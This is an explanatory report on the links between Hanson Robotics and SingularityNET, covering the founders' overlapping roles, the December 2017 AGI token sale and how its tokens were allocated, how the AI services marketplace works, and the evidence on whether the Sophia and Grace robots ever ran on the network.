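# Hanson Robotics and SingularityNET: the Sophia robot and the AGI token

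## How did SingularityNET come out of Hanson Robotics, and who worked for both?

Hanson Robotics is a Hong Kong company that builds humanoid robots with expressive faces. SingularityNET is an online marketplace where people and AI programs can buy services from other AI programs, using the marketplace's own digital coin. Ben Goertzel, then chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, founded SingularityNET in 2017 with David Hanson, the robot company's founder, and Simone Giacomelli, a blockchain entrepreneur. Hanson Robotics' robot Sophia was the project's most famous prospective customer when it raised $36 million from coin buyers that December.

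Hanson came to robots through art. He told Jewell (2018), in an interview for the World Intellectual Property Organization, that he had a degree in film and animation, had worked as a professional sculptor, and had developed robots at Disney's Imagineering division. He founded Hanson Robotics in Dallas in 2007 and moved it to Hong Kong in 2013. By 2018 it employed around 50 people and had built its business on renting, leasing and maintaining robots.

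Sophia has rubbery skin over motors that imitate the major muscles of the face. Hanson Robotics first activated the robot in February 2016. GovTech's *Soulful Robots* reported that by May 2017 Sophia had been on *The Tonight Show* and the cover of *Elle* Brazil. In October 2017, Saudi Arabia made the robot a citizen. SingularityNET could therefore benefit from fame that Sophia already had.

Goertzel trained as a mathematician and has spent most of his career on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with the broad mental abilities of a human. Nearly all the AI of 2017 was "narrow", meaning that a program built to play Go, drive a car or look for credit card fraud could not do the other tasks. His approach to AGI is OpenCog, an open-source software framework in which programs for reasoning, learning and memory work on a shared store of knowledge. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel,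 Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) presents a version rewritten mostly from scratch. SingularityNET also named its coin AGI, so "AGI token" here means the coin and "AGI" alone means the machine.

### Blockchains, smart contracts and a toy bear

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers maintain together, so no single party controls it. Bitcoin uses one to record who owns which coins. SingularityNET chose Ethereum for its first version, a blockchain that can also run smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically once its terms are met. The contract holds the money and releases it, so strangers can trade without a middleman.

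Barclay, in *Hong Kong scientist behind Sophia the robot sets sights on artificial intelligence*, gave an example of how this might be used. A toymaker needs its walking bear to avoid obstacles. Writing the navigation software would be expensive, so the toymaker buys it on the network, much as a phone owner buys an app.

Built on Cardano's *SingularityNET*, a later outside summary, gives the steps in more detail. A developer lists a program (an "agent", in the network's vocabulary) in a public registry. The toymaker finds it through a search page and deposits tokens in a smart contract, which holds them in escrow for a set time. The bear's requests then go to the agent, and small payments pass directly between the two sides without waiting for the blockchain to confirm each one. The developer claims the tokens, the toymaker rates the service, and a developer whose ratings fall too low loses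 voting rights. An agent can also hire another agent, and a robot could in principle pay for the AI services it uses.

A project can raise money before its network exists through a token sale, also known as an initial coin offering or ICO, in which it creates coins and sells them to the public. Buyers get coins, usually without any shares. They can spend the coins on the network once it works, or sell them to someone else in the meantime.

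### From a robot "mind-cloud" to a marketplace

Goertzel said in a 2020 interview, excerpted as *Sophia is not AGI (Ben Goertzel)* from AI Podcast Clips with Lex Fridman, that he met Hanson in about 2007 at a futurist conference where both were speaking. They both loved the science fiction writer Philip K. Dick and wanted to build benevolent AGI. Goertzel wanted to do it with an abstract algorithm that could absorb human values, while Hanson wanted a machine that could look people in the eye, make them love it and love them back.

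Goertzel moved to Hong Kong in 2011 for personal reasons and worked there on AGI research and on software for predicting stock and futures prices. He invited Hanson to give a talk at Hong Kong Polytechnic University and introduced him to investors, whose money paid for Hanson Robotics to move to the city. Goertzel had no job with the company then, and he took little part in it at first. Later he began to think about how to make the robots smarter, and he was the company's chief scientist and head of software for "a few years".

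The idea behind SingularityNET dates from that period. Goertzel and Hanson imagined a "mind-cloud", a single intelligence running on computers around the world, with many copies of Sophia among its faces. Ingham's *Hanson Robotics* covers the November 2017 Web Summit in Lisbon, where Goertzel said the idea appealed because whatever one robot learned would go into the cloud, and another robot or a phone app could then use it. The scheme also suited Hanson, who, according to Goertzel, had always wanted Sophia to be a platform on which anyone could try out their own AI. Goertzel said Hanson was less attached to OpenCog, which Goertzel called "my thing".

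Hanson Robotics already had a similar system in-house. In 2017, Lee's *This company wants to grow AI by using blockchain* quoted Goertzel as saying that the company had made "a cloud-based infrastructure for robot intelligence" and now wanted to develop it further. The system lacked a way for outsiders to contribute programs and get paid for them.

Giacomelli had founded Vulpem, a blockchain software consultancy. In *The DAO of Sophia*, Hanson, Goertzel and Lake write that he visited Hanson Robotics in Hong Kong in May 2017, and that he and Goertzel were soon working out how to build the mind-cloud with existing blockchain technology. They call this the first clear formulation of SingularityNET.

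The founders gave this account in a 2021 post on the Hanson Robotics website that promotes another joint project, and no 2017 report of the visit has turned up. The account fits the other dates. The Org's career profile *Ben Goertzel* lists him as chief executive of SingularityNET from June 2017, a month after the visit. Goertzel said in 2020 that he and Hanson had discussed the mind-cloud "for quite a while" before founding anything, so the new idea that May would have been the blockchain.

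Within months, Goertzel was presenting the project in Singapore, San Francisco and Lisbon, usually with Sophia beside him. Bitcoin Magazine's *Creating a Blockchain-Based Network of Interoperable Artificial Intelligences* introduced it in late 2017 as the brainchild of Goertzel and Hanson, with Giacomelli as a co-founder. The white paper, which set out the design for buyers, appeared the same year. *A Neuro-Symbolic Humanlike Arm Controller for Sophia the Robot* (2020) credits the white paper in its reference list to Goertzel, Giacomelli, Hanson and Cassio Pennachin, a long-standing collaborator of Goertzel's.

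The founders set up a legal body for the project, the non-profit SingularityNET Foundation. Sources disagree about where it was first based. Barclay called it a Swiss non-profit, and finews.asia's *Swiss Firm Breaks Crypto Record* also placed it in Switzerland in early 2018. But Prodigy PR's *SingularityNET Arrives In Switzerland Counseled By STORM Partners* (2024) announced that the foundation had just moved from Amsterdam to Zug, and SingularityNET's *Decentralization Blueprint*, a governance study from the same year, also describes a move from the Netherlands. The foundation may have left Switzerland and come back, or the early reports may have been imprecise, perhaps because Bitcoin Suisse, the firm that handled the token sale, was Swiss. Extracts from the company registers would show where the foundation was first registered.

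### Who held posts at both

Only two people have documented roles at both organisations, and they were the most important figures. The table also includes Giacomelli and the engineer who comes closest to being the third.

| Person | Hanson Robotics | SingularityNET |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ben Goertzel | Chief scientist and head of software; start date unclear, ended March 2019. Chief science adviser afterwards | Co-founder; chief executive since June 2017 |
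| David Hanson | Founder (2007); chief executive until the end of January 2019; then chairman and chief creative officer | Co-founder (2017) |
| Simone Giacomelli | No post found | Co-founder (2017); also founder of Vulpem |
| Eddie Monroe | Led software work on Sophia for a 2017 study; employer unclear | No post found |

Sources differ on when Goertzel stopped being chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, because some kept using the title after he left the role. Hanson still called him the company's chief scientist in the September 2018 interview with Jewell. Milken Institute's *Ben Goertzel*, a 2019 speaker profile, also gives him that title, as does the introduction to the full Lex Fridman Podcast episode, *Ben Goertzel* (2020). The Org ends his time as chief scientist in March 2019. Coruzant's *Dr. Ben Goertzel* agrees on "early 2019" and gives his title after that as chief science adviser.

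The company's own announcements also support this. Hanson Robotics changed its leadership that winter. Jeanne Lim became chief executive on February 1, and Hanson became chairman, chief creative officer and acting chief technology officer (Hanson Robotics, 2019). On April 11 the company appointed Amit Kumar Pandey, from SoftBank Robotics Europe, as chief technology officer and chief science officer, effective immediately (Hanson Robotics, 2019). Goertzel used the past tense about the job in the same interview that introduced him as chief scientist, and said that he "stepped back" once he got deeply into blockchain. March 2019 is therefore the best available date for the end of his time in that role. On that dating, he ran SingularityNET and led science at Hanson Robotics at the same time for about 21 months, including the whole token sale.

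Hanson's position at SingularityNET is less clear. He and Goertzel both call him a co-founder. He has also been described as its robotics lead or its chairman, but the documented chairmanship is at Hanson Robotics. The caption on a Web Summit photograph republished by Human Rights Watch identifies Sophia as "Chief Humanoid, Hanson Robotics & SingularityNET".

Below founder level, the evidence of overlap between the two organizations is mostly joint research. *Humanoid Robots as Agents of Human Consciousness Expansion* (2017) describes Loving AI, a project on which Goertzel and Hanson worked with the researchers Mossbridge and Monroe. Sophia led volunteers through guided exercises, and Monroe was in charge of adapting the robot's software. In the paper he recalls a session in which Sophia fell silent, apparently because of a glitch, and the volunteer, who took the silence as part of the exercise,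 seemed deeply moved. He says he asked "the HR software developer" about it afterwards. HR surely stands for Hanson Robotics, so the phrase suggests that Monroe did not work for the company.

The same group kept publishing together. A 2019 conference paper on measuring the "consciousness" of an AI system while it read and talked had more than ten authors, including Goertzel, Hanson and Iklé. Iklé also co-wrote the 2023 OpenCog paper. Co-authorship is weak evidence of employment, and these papers don't show who paid whom. By 2021 Hanson and Goertzel were writing of a "global Hanson / Singularity team" working on a new robot, but they didn't name its members.

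### The legal and financial tie

Accounts differ on how the two organizations were formally related. Lee and Ingham both presented SingularityNET in 2017 as a project of Hanson Robotics. Goertzel, speaking as the company's chief scientist, encouraged this by telling Lee that "we've launched" it. finews.asia called it a spin-off. According to Built on Cardano, four organizations formed the foundation: Hanson Robotics, the OpenCog Foundation, Vulpem and Novamente, an AI consultancy.

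"Spin-off" is probably the least accurate of these descriptions. It usually means a company carved out of a parent, with the parent or its owners holding the shares. A foundation has no shareholders, so Hanson Robotics could help create one but not own it. The finews.asia article is also careless elsewhere, since it calls Hanson Robotics American and credits Goertzel with building Sophia. "Project of Hanson Robotics" describes where the idea came from and how its founders first pitched it, but not its legal form. The four-founder version fits that form best, though it comes from a third party, not a founding deed.

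Later documents treat the two as separate. The *Decentralization Blueprint* lists the foundation's members as its board, employees, contractors and token holders, and no parent company. Prodigy PR names Hanson Robotics as a partner of SingularityNET, alongside the network equipment maker Cisco and the blockchain Cardano.

Very little is public about the financial ties between the two organisations. Both funded OpenCog, according to LittleSis, a database of ties between influential people and institutions. No record has surfaced that shows or rules out that Hanson Robotics or its shareholders received AGI tokens, a share of the $36 million, or a fee for Sophia's appearances. Hanson Robotics is a private company whose accounts are not public, and those accounts would not have to include payments made to a founder personally.

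The first shared business with a clear structure was Awakening Health, a later joint venture between Hanson Robotics and Singularity Studio, a SingularityNET spin-off. By 2021 it was building Grace, a robot for healthcare and elderly care. In the same 2021 post, Hanson and Goertzel proposed a joint non-profit, SophiaDAO, to take over guiding Sophia from Hanson Robotics in stages. They intended it to receive full rights to Sophia's intellectual property only once its members judged the robot's mind comparable to an adult human's. SingularityNET therefore still did not hold the rights to Sophia, its best-known face, four years after its founding.

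## How did the December 2017 token sale work, and what part did Sophia play in it?

Buyers in the December 2017 sale got AGI tokens rather than shares. SingularityNET had not yet opened the marketplace where they could spend the tokens, so they were betting that people would eventually want to buy AI services there.

### One request, step by step

The toymaker in Barclay's example hires one agent and pays it. The founders were more interested in agents that hire other agents. An early example from SingularityNET's documentation is an agent that summarizes documents for corporate work groups. Suppose a company sends it a long report with some pages in German, which the agent can't process. The job would then go roughly like this:

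1. The company finds the summarizer in the registry, which in SingularityNET's code is a smart contract that customers can search by organization, service name or tag. It puts AGI tokens into a second contract, the multi-party escrow.
2. The company sends the report to the summarizer's server. A program there called the daemon, which SingularityNET supplies, checks the payment and passes the report to the AI.
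3. The summarizer looks up a translation agent in the same registry, puts some of its own tokens into escrow and sends over the German pages.
4. The translator returns the pages in English and claims its tokens. The summarizer finishes the job, sends the summary to the company and claims its own tokens. Its profit is the difference between the two prices.

Giacomelli told The Innovator (2017), two months before the sale, that the agents would also agree on the price between themselves.

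The AI itself never runs on the blockchain, which would be far too slow and expensive for a large model. Mafrur (2025) explains in *AI-Based Crypto Tokens*, a review comparing ten such projects, that SingularityNET's services sit on outside servers, while the blockchain handles finding them, paying them and tracking their reputation. The contract can therefore confirm that the translator has a valid claim to its tokens, but not that the translation is good. To judge quality, the customer depends on ratings from earlier customers.

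### Why a marketplace, and why a token?

Goertzel's main argument was against "a few companies essentially owning AI" by hiring every researcher and buying every startup, as he told *Wired* in a remark that Motley (2017) repeated in *SingularityNET is launching an ICO to help fund their blockchain-based AI platform*. If that went on, he said, human-level AI would eventually come from those companies. An open market would let a programmer anywhere sell AI without working for one of them.

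He also made a technical argument at the Web Summit in Lisbon. According to Ingham, he said that a Go program could consult a geometry program when it needed one, and a self-driving car could look up an obstacle it didn't recognize. He argued that connecting enough narrow programs in this way would move the whole system toward general intelligence. He was more careful with Bitcoin Magazine, saying that the network would not remove the need for basic research on reasoning, learning and memory. He also told the magazine that the design was practical and would become "a large and lucrative business", but that his and Hanson's deeper motives were transhumanist, meaning they wanted to use technology to change the human condition radically.

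A marketplace for other people's software doesn't need its own coin; app stores charge in dollars. According to VentureBeat, the case for the token was that it would allow payments anywhere in the world that nobody could block, and that it would help with "assignment of credit", the problem of working out how much each agent contributed to a joint result. In the example above, the translator's fee roughly measures its contribution, but a fee in dollars would do that equally well, so the argument about blocked payments seems stronger.

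SingularityNET also set aside some tokens to reward useful agents. According to Built on Cardano, token holders would make most of the major decisions in the network's early phases, while the foundation managed it day to day. Davids, Jedd and Tartakovsky (2017), in *SingularityNET (AGI) ICO Analysis*, explain that each agent would have a staking reputation, which its owner could raise by buying more tokens, and a rating reputation, which depended on how it compared with other agents. An agent would need both to take part in governance, so buying tokens would not be enough by itself.

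Selling tokens also raised money. Goertzel told Bitcoin Magazine that SingularityNET would be competing with Google and Facebook, and that a "war chest" would make this easier.

### From Lisbon to the sale

SingularityNET announced the sale at the Web Summit on November 7, 2017. Ingham describes the presentation as a debate about the future of AI between two Hanson Robotics robots, Sophia and Professor Einstein. Goertzel made the case for the project alongside them. Sophia's lines gave the basic pitch, including the promise of "a cloud-based market of AI modules that my robot mind can draw on". SingularityNET had given the robot the title "Chief Humanoid". *SingularityNET Announces Details of Token Sale*, a repost of the project's announcement, describes the appearance as the first time a robot had asked humans for money to expand its intelligence.

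The terms followed on November 28. The sale would open on December 8 at about noon in New York, with no minimum purchase. Buyers had to register beforehand on a "whitelist" and enter the amount they wanted to spend. SingularityNET would sell 500 million tokens, some privately and the rest to the public, and would stop when it had sold them all, when it had raised $36 million, or after 24 days. It had not finished negotiating the private deals, so the public did not know how many tokens would be left.

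Sophia also appeared in a promotional video, and reporters wrote about the idea of a robot raising money for itself. Inverse titled its article *Sophia the Robot is Crowdfunding AI 'Global Brain' to Make Herself Smarter*. Motley thought the robot's part in the announcement was possibly the most interesting thing about the story.

Marcello Mari of SingularityNET told VentureBeat that people were mistaken about how developed AI was, and that Sophia could not "write a pitch or even conceive the problem". He said an AI able to decide what was best for its own brain was perhaps 15 years away. So people wrote the appeal and Sophia delivered it. Anyone who read that article before the sale could have known this, but the video and the headlines probably reached many more people.

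The published figures don't show how many buyers came because of Sophia. Coin sales were booming in late 2017, and Goertzel had his own following. In a short note on his website after the sale (*SingularityNET's Ben Goertzel has a grand vision for the future of AI*), he thanked new collaborators and credited six months of work on publicity, fundraising, token design and "legalese", but didn't mention the robot.

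By the time of VentureBeat's article, nearly 10,000 people had registered and pledged more than $150 million, over four times the cap. In response, SingularityNET postponed the sale to the second half of December. VentureBeat also reported that SingularityNET planned to spend 32% of the proceeds on business development (including 5% for charitable and social projects), 26% on network infrastructure, and the rest on AI and connected devices. For proceeds of $36 million, those shares are about $11.5 million, $9.4 million and $15.1 million.

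CryptoSlate's *About SingularityNET* gives December 21 as both the first and last day of the sale.

### Sold out in a minute

SingularityNET published the sale's results the next day, in a press release that FinSMEs (2017) printed in full. More than 20,000 people had registered and asked for $361 million worth of tokens. Identity and anti-money-laundering checks cut the pool to 5,000. The public sale then sold out in less than 60 seconds, "bringing the total collection to $36 million USD".

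The sale's $36 million cap included private sales, which were arranged separately. Only the public's share sold in a minute, and SingularityNET's announcements don't give the size of that share. The common claim that SingularityNET raised $36 million in a minute, still repeated on the coin price tracker CoinMarketCap, is therefore probably wrong. *SingularityNet ICO Review*, an anonymous post from around the time of the sale, claims that big investors took much of the cap and that most small ones couldn't get in. It cites no evidence, but the sale's terms allowed this.

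The preparation done before the sale helps explain why it went so fast. Most of the time in an ordinary fundraising goes into finding buyers, persuading them and checking who they are, and here all of that was finished before the sale opened. Thousands of approved people knew the opening time and knew that pledges had far exceeded the supply, so they had good reason to buy at once. If the public had got the whole $36 million and all 5,000 approved buyers had bought equally, each would have spent $7,200. The $361 million in pledges averages about $18,000 per registrant. A fairly small part of the approved pool could therefore have used up the supply, depending on the limit for each buyer, which the press release mentions but does not specify.

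Other token sales had sold out about as fast. *Startup Raises $35 Million in 30 Seconds With Crypto-Currency Offering* (Ingram, 2017) covered a sale by the web browser company Brave that June. Crowdfund Insider's *Fastest ICO Ever?* noted that Gifto had also just sold out in a minute.

There is more reason to doubt the $361 million figure than the $36 million one. Both come from SingularityNET, but the larger figure is the total that people requested on a form. The announced terms mention no deposit, and anyone who expected to receive only part of an order had a reason to request more than they wanted. The total also includes requests from about 15,000 registrants who dropped out or failed the checks. Real demand was clearly above the cap, since the tokens sold out, but it may have been well below ten times the cap.

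Giacomelli presented the cap as restraint, saying in the press release that it was responsible not to take too much money while "guaranteeing everybody the opportunity to participate". That description is generous, since three quarters of the registrants did not take part in the sale.

### What the tokens cost

SingularityNET created 1 billion tokens. The analysis by Davids and colleagues and the anonymous review give the same split of these tokens, presumably because both took it from the project's own documents. The sale raised $36 million for 500 million tokens, an average of 7.2 cents each. The last column values each share at that price.

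| Share | Percentage | Tokens | Value at 7.2 cents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private and public sale | 50% | 500 million | $36.00 million |
| Reward pool | 20% | 200 million | $14.40 million |
| Founders and core team | 18% | 180 million | $12.96 million |
| Foundation, for future development | 8% | 80 million | $5.76 million |
| Bounties for supporters of the campaign | 4% | 40 million | $2.88 million |
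| Total | 100% | 1 billion | $72.00 million |

The 7.2 cents is an average over private and public buyers, who may have paid different prices. Token projects often gave early private buyers a discount, but neither a discount nor a private price appears in the announced terms. If private buyers had bought half the tokens at 20% off, for example, they would have paid 6.4 cents per token and the public 8 cents.

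The team's $13 million was in tokens, not cash. Davids and colleagues say that the founders' tokens and the reward pool would vest over time, which left 62% of the supply available at first. Selling 180 million tokens quickly would also have pushed the price down. Still, the founders, including David Hanson, had a large personal stake in the token's price. Hanson presumably stood to receive part of the 18%, although neither review breaks it down by person.

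The analysis also lists Eddie Monroe, who led the software work on Sophia for the Loving AI study, as a research scientist at SingularityNET. It also lists Linas Vepstas, an AI researcher on the team who had spent more than three years as a research scientist at Hanson Robotics. Vepstas is a third person, after Goertzel and Hanson, with documented jobs at both organizations, though he may not have held them at the same time.

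### The token after the sale

SingularityNET distanced itself from trading in the token, probably for legal reasons. In a statement quoted in the anonymous review, it said it had made no formal arrangements with exchanges and would not support resale, but that some major exchanges had told it they would list the token anyway. Under the Howey test in US law, an asset can count as a security, with much stricter rules, if people put money into a common venture expecting to profit from others' work. Davids and colleagues thought the AGI token was unlikely to count as a security. The anonymous reviewer recommended the token for its "flipping potential", so at least some of the interest came from people who wanted to resell it and had no need for AI services.

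Early buyers could have made large profits. According to an article republished by CryptoNewz, the token peaked at around $2.30 after its release and then settled at around 74 cents, still ten times the average sale price. But the article's figures are inconsistent. At 74 cents, the 500 million tokens from the sale would have been worth $370 million, while the article's estimate is $30–75 million. It is believable that the price rose after the sale, but the exact peak is unreliable.

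SingularityNET had planned to release a public beta of its marketplace that worked fully with AGI tokens at the time of the sale, and the full marketplace by the end of 2018. The Sociable reported that the beta went live on Ethereum on February 28, 2019, 14 months after the sale.

SingularityNET later replaced the AGI token with AGIX and expanded to Cardano, partly to lower transaction costs. In 2024 it announced that it would merge tokens with two other AI projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, under the name Artificial Superintelligence Alliance. A smaller project, CUDOS, joined them. Mafrur describes a two-stage plan in which holders would first exchange AGIX and OCEAN for Fetch.ai's token, FET, which would then become a new token called ASI. The second stage has taken a long time. EconoTimes' *Bybit Lists FETUSDT Perpetual With Leverage Available Up to 75x* (2026) shows that on December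 4, 2026, the exchange Bybit still used the name FET when it opened a new contract for betting on the alliance token's price.

FET has lost most of its value. InsideBitcoins' *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (FET) Price, Chart & Market Cap* listed it at 12.5 cents on November 27, 2026, down 53% from a year earlier and 96.4% from its peak of $3.45. The FET in circulation was worth about $290 million. Trading was heavy, at $80 million in a day.

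Some holders never exchanged their AGIX. MEXC's *SingularityNET (AGIX) Tokenomics* listed about 278 million still in circulation in February 2026, at 7.4 cents each. Walen (2026), in *SingularityNET Self Reported Market Cap Reaches $98.84 Million (AGIX)*, gave a July price of 8.2 cents, close to the 2017 price of 7.2 cents. But only about $5,550 worth traded that day, so a large holder could not have sold anywhere near that price.

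### Did the marketplace offer anything new?

Mafrur's review is skeptical of AI tokens in general. Its main objection is that when the AI runs outside the blockchain, a customer can't verify that the provider ran the promised model, or ran it properly. Escrow and ratings reduce the risk of cheating, but they add friction and can't guarantee a correct answer.

The other objection is commercial, since developers won't list services where there are no customers, and customers won't come until there are good services. In the review, Mafrur names SingularityNET and Ocean Protocol as projects that had made real progress on infrastructure but had limited traction. Mafrur writes that many of their offerings differed little from what people could already get through ordinary web services or free public repositories, and that usage remained "modest". Customers also had to set up a digital wallet and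 buy tokens first.

The review is based on how the projects are designed and gives no transaction counts for SingularityNET, so "modest" could describe a wide range of usage. It is also not entirely consistent, since it calls the network's adoption "gradual yet steadily expanding" elsewhere. The objection about verification is the stronger of the two because it doesn't depend on usage figures.

SingularityNET does not seem to have replied to Mafrur directly. The closest thing to a reply is Goertzel's interview with DL News, *SingularityNET CEO on the ASI Alliance and the future of decentralised AGI*. Goertzel agreed that existing blockchains were inadequate for AI agents, because they only settle payments, while agents also need computing power, memory and coordination. His solution was ASI:Chain, a new blockchain then in development, whose smart contracts would be able to reason themselves.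 Its programming language would let people check what a contract will do before it runs.

This would help with AI written as contracts in that language, but it is much less clear whether it would help with a large neural network on a private server, which is what most customers now mean by AI. Goertzel expected the first real demand to be for computing power and memory. He expected customers to pay in stablecoins, which keep a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar, although the AGI token's main purpose in 2017 had been to pay for services.

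## Was Sophia ever run on the network?

Sophia was probably never run on the network. SingularityNET and Hanson Robotics announced several ways to connect Sophia, and later the care robot Grace, to the marketplace, and engineers built some of the parts. But no evidence has surfaced that either robot used a SingularityNET agent in a public appearance. The table separates what the organizations announced, what they built, and what they showed working. "None found" doesn't rule out private tests.

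| Plan | Announced | Built | Shown in use on the network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sophia buys services from other agents | 2017 | None found | None found |
| Sophia's abilities go on sale to others | 2017 | Dialogue, face and speech programs in development by February 2019 | None found |
| Grace runs on the network | 2021 | The robot and its dialogue software, but no link to paid agents found | None found |
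| Grace's AI modules use the Cardano blockchain | September 2021 | None found | None found |
| SophiaDAO takes over guiding Sophia | March 2021 | A published plan, but no working organization found | None found |

### The promise

The 2017 white paper promised that Sophia would be one of the network's first agents, according to Futurism's *The World's First Robot Citizen Needs Your Help to Become Smarter* (2017). Other developers could use the robot's "cognitive services", and Sophia would benefit from the other agents' intelligence. Goertzel showed parts of a draft to Bitcoin Magazine, which reported that humanoid robots like Sophia would carry network nodes.

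The boldest version of the claim appeared with Giulio Di Sturco's photographs of the robot on LensCulture's *Sophia* page. According to the page, an AI brain for Sophia would be the first complex system on the network, and the robot's new mind would be "a core node of the blockchain". That makes little sense literally, because a blockchain's nodes are the computers that maintain it. The writer presumably meant that Sophia would be one of the most important agents on the network.

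All of this was described as still to come. Ingham reported that Goertzel talked at the Web Summit about what would happen "when we have these robots running on" the platform. The idea soon reached the research literature, where Lopes and Alexandre (2018) noted in *An Overview of Blockchain Integration with Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* that the project's authors liked to cite Sophia as both a test and a client.

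### What "running on the network" would mean

If Sophia were a customer of the network, its control software would pay a translation agent to translate a visitor's German question into English before choosing a reply. The robot would also be a seller if its own programs took paid requests. A game studio might send a line of dialogue to Sophia's facial expression program and get back the movements for an animated face.

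Selling Sophia's software on the network doesn't require the robot. Hanson Robotics could put a copy of the facial expression program on a server and list it on the network while Sophia was switched off. Saying that some of Sophia's software was published there is a much weaker claim than saying that Sophia ran on the network. If the network went down, a robot that depended on it would lose some abilities, while a robot whose makers had only published a few modules would work as before.

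The blockchain lists escrow deposits under an address instead of a name, so an outsider would find it very hard to identify Sophia's purchases unless Hanson Robotics published the robot's address. The best evidence is therefore what the people who built and operated the robot wrote about its software.

### Script, chatbot and OpenCog

In a 2018 post on his website, Goertzel described three systems for controlling Sophia:

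1. A "timeline editor" plays a script that staff prepared in advance. They used it for speeches and for some interviews in which they knew the questions beforehand.
2. A chatbot chooses from a large set of response templates, using the context and a limited understanding of what the person said. It sometimes takes a reply from an online source or generates one partly at random.
3. OpenCog, Goertzel's own framework, controls the robot. It was still mostly a research system.

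Goertzel wrote that most of Sophia's public appearances used the script or the chatbot, though he and Hanson preferred not to know what the robot would say next.

Goertzel's examples of OpenCog in use were demonstrations and research. At a 2016 conference on AGI, Sophia held a conversation using statistical models that the team had trained on Philip K. Dick's novels. The same year, Han, another Hanson robot, used OpenCog to work through some logical arguments, with logic that Goertzel called "trivial". The Loving AI meditation pilot in fall 2017 ran on a simple chatbot script. The team switched to OpenCog for the larger study that followed at Sofia University in Palo Alto because it combined perception, action and language more flexibly, though Goertzel called this "frankly not a highly sophisticated use of OpenCog".

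He also wrote that OpenCog had become stable enough to control the robot in real time only in the few months before the post. So when SingularityNET sold its tokens in December 2017, even OpenCog, the part of the plan that Goertzel had worked on longest, could not yet reliably control Sophia.

Thomas Riccio's *Sophia Robot* (2021) describes Sophia from the writers' side. Riccio is a theater professor at the University of Texas at Dallas, where Hanson was once his PhD student. He returned to Hanson Robotics as creative director from 2018 to early 2019 and worked only on Sophia. Citing Jeanne Lim, who later became chief executive, he writes that about 90% of Sophia's events initially followed a script. As the software improved, the robot could also switch between script and chatbot during an event, or stay in chatbot mode throughout.

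Some of the scripts were elaborate. In July 2018 the robot spoke Amharic at a technology expo in Addis Ababa and addressed a few lines to Lucy, the 3.2-million-year-old fossil, at Ethiopia's National Museum. Riccio directed a scripted dialogue for a commencement speech at the Rhode Island School of Design and rehearsed it with the school's president. In the dialogue, Sophia asked about becoming a student.

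Riccio quotes Audrey Brown, one of the first writers for the character, on how the robot handled unscripted conversation. The robot recorded the person's speech and sent the audio over the internet to Google, whose servers turned it into a line of lowercase text without punctuation. A dialogue program on board the robot then searched the text for keywords and picked a reply with matching gestures. Speech recognition caused most of the failures. It worked best with American English, so some British people put on American accents, and it couldn't handle sentences of three or four clauses. While the robot waited for a result, it ran preset head and face movements that made it look thoughtful.

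Sophia therefore already depended on an outside AI service from Google, one of the companies Goertzel wanted SingularityNET to compete with. Replacing that service with a speech recognition agent on the network would probably have been a fairly small change to the robot's software. The change couldn't have happened during the token sale or Sophia's most famous appearances, because the network's public beta didn't open until February 2019. The services Sophia used after that date are better evidence of whether it ever ran on the network.

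### From "soon" to a list of parts

In the same 2018 post, Goertzel wrote that his work on Sophia's software didn't yet involve SingularityNET "extensively" but soon would. His team planned to put OpenCog at the center of Hanson AI, the company's control software, which would then make it easier to connect the robot to agents on the network. He expected to add the agents gradually over the next year. Hanson AI Labs, a group inside Hanson Robotics formerly called MindCloud, was already working closely with SingularityNET's AI team.

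The word "extensively" leaves room for some small use of the network, but Goertzel gave no example. Hanson talked about both Sophia and SingularityNET in his September 2018 interview with Jewell and didn't say the robot used the network either.

In its second white paper, SingularityNET (2019) listed the services it was developing for social robots. They included a dialogue engine called GHOST, which ran on OpenCog, and a program for generating facial expressions. Others would recognize faces, emotions and gestures, follow a person's gaze, detect laughter, or separate the voices of several people talking at once. The list also included speech recognition, which Sophia was getting from Google.

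According to the white paper, the team also planned to give Sophia a "genuine model of mind" for the first time during 2019, which would track what the person in front of the robot was thinking, feeling and trying to do. Sophia would keep this model between sessions so that it could get to know someone. SingularityNET gave three reasons for continuing to experiment with Sophia: the robot's expressive face, the team's familiarity with the system, and the robot's "global media presence".

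Some of the listed programs may have gone on sale when the beta opened at the end of that month, which would count as publishing modules. Whether Sophia itself would use the network depended on who ran the robot, and that was changing. Goertzel stepped down as chief scientist of Hanson Robotics that March, just as the connection he had promised became possible. His departure can't have helped, but no source blames it for the lack of progress.

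By October 2020 Hanson Robotics had a new model, Sophia 2020, but the company's description of a typical conversation still did not mention the network. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Humanlike Arm Controller for Sophia the Robot*, Hanson and three colleagues explain that vision software first detects a face, and the robot makes eye contact and smiles. Speech recognition then turns the person's words into text for the dialogue software. The robot still used Google's speech recognition, along with a system called Open Speech, and its voice came from the company CereProc.

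The paper also describes a form of control missing from Goertzel's list: operators could capture a person's facial movements with an Apple device and stream them live to the robot's face. Hanson Robotics had also joined a team that was entering Sophia, under shared human and AI control, in the ANA Avatar XPrize, a competition for remotely operated robots.

### Grace

"SingularityNET's AI" can mean software written by SingularityNET's staff or agents that run on its marketplace. Awakening Health's robot Grace certainly used the first kind, and the publicity made it easy to assume that it also used the second. Robotics & Innovation's *Joint venture developing humanoid medical assistant* reported that the venture had adapted the Sophia 2020 platform and SingularityNET's "blockchain-based AI". But in March 2021 Hanson and colleagues, who were much closer to the project, wrote that Grace's mind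 was still under development and was "architected for deployment" on the network. Their wording suggests that it hadn't been deployed there yet.

David Lake, Awakening Health's chief executive, planned to mass-produce a beta version of Grace by August 2021 and to deploy the robot fully in 2022 in places including Hong Kong, mainland China, Japan and Korea, according to Virgin Radio Dubai's *Meet Grace, the healthcare robot COVID-19 created*. In September 2021, IOHK, the company behind Cardano, announced that Grace's AI modules would use the Cardano blockchain. Its *Cardano enters the age of AI as it welcomes Grace* (2021) presents Cardano as a secure, private environment that would help the robot meet American health privacy rules and European data protection law. Cardano would presumably have handled payments, permissions or records, not the AI itself. No later report of Grace using Cardano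 has surfaced.

*Awakening Health Through Robotics* (Amante, 2022) gives the most detailed account of Grace's software. Amante was an intern on SingularityNET's dialogue team for the robot from October 2021 to June 2022. The system worked mainly by rules, each with a condition and an effect. For example, if a patient asked for a joke, a rule made Grace tell one. The team used Google's DialogFlow, sentence templates and text patterns to recognize the same request in different wordings. A list of goals determined what the robot did next. Only one goal could be active at a time, and the newest came first, so a patient could interrupt one activity by asking for another.

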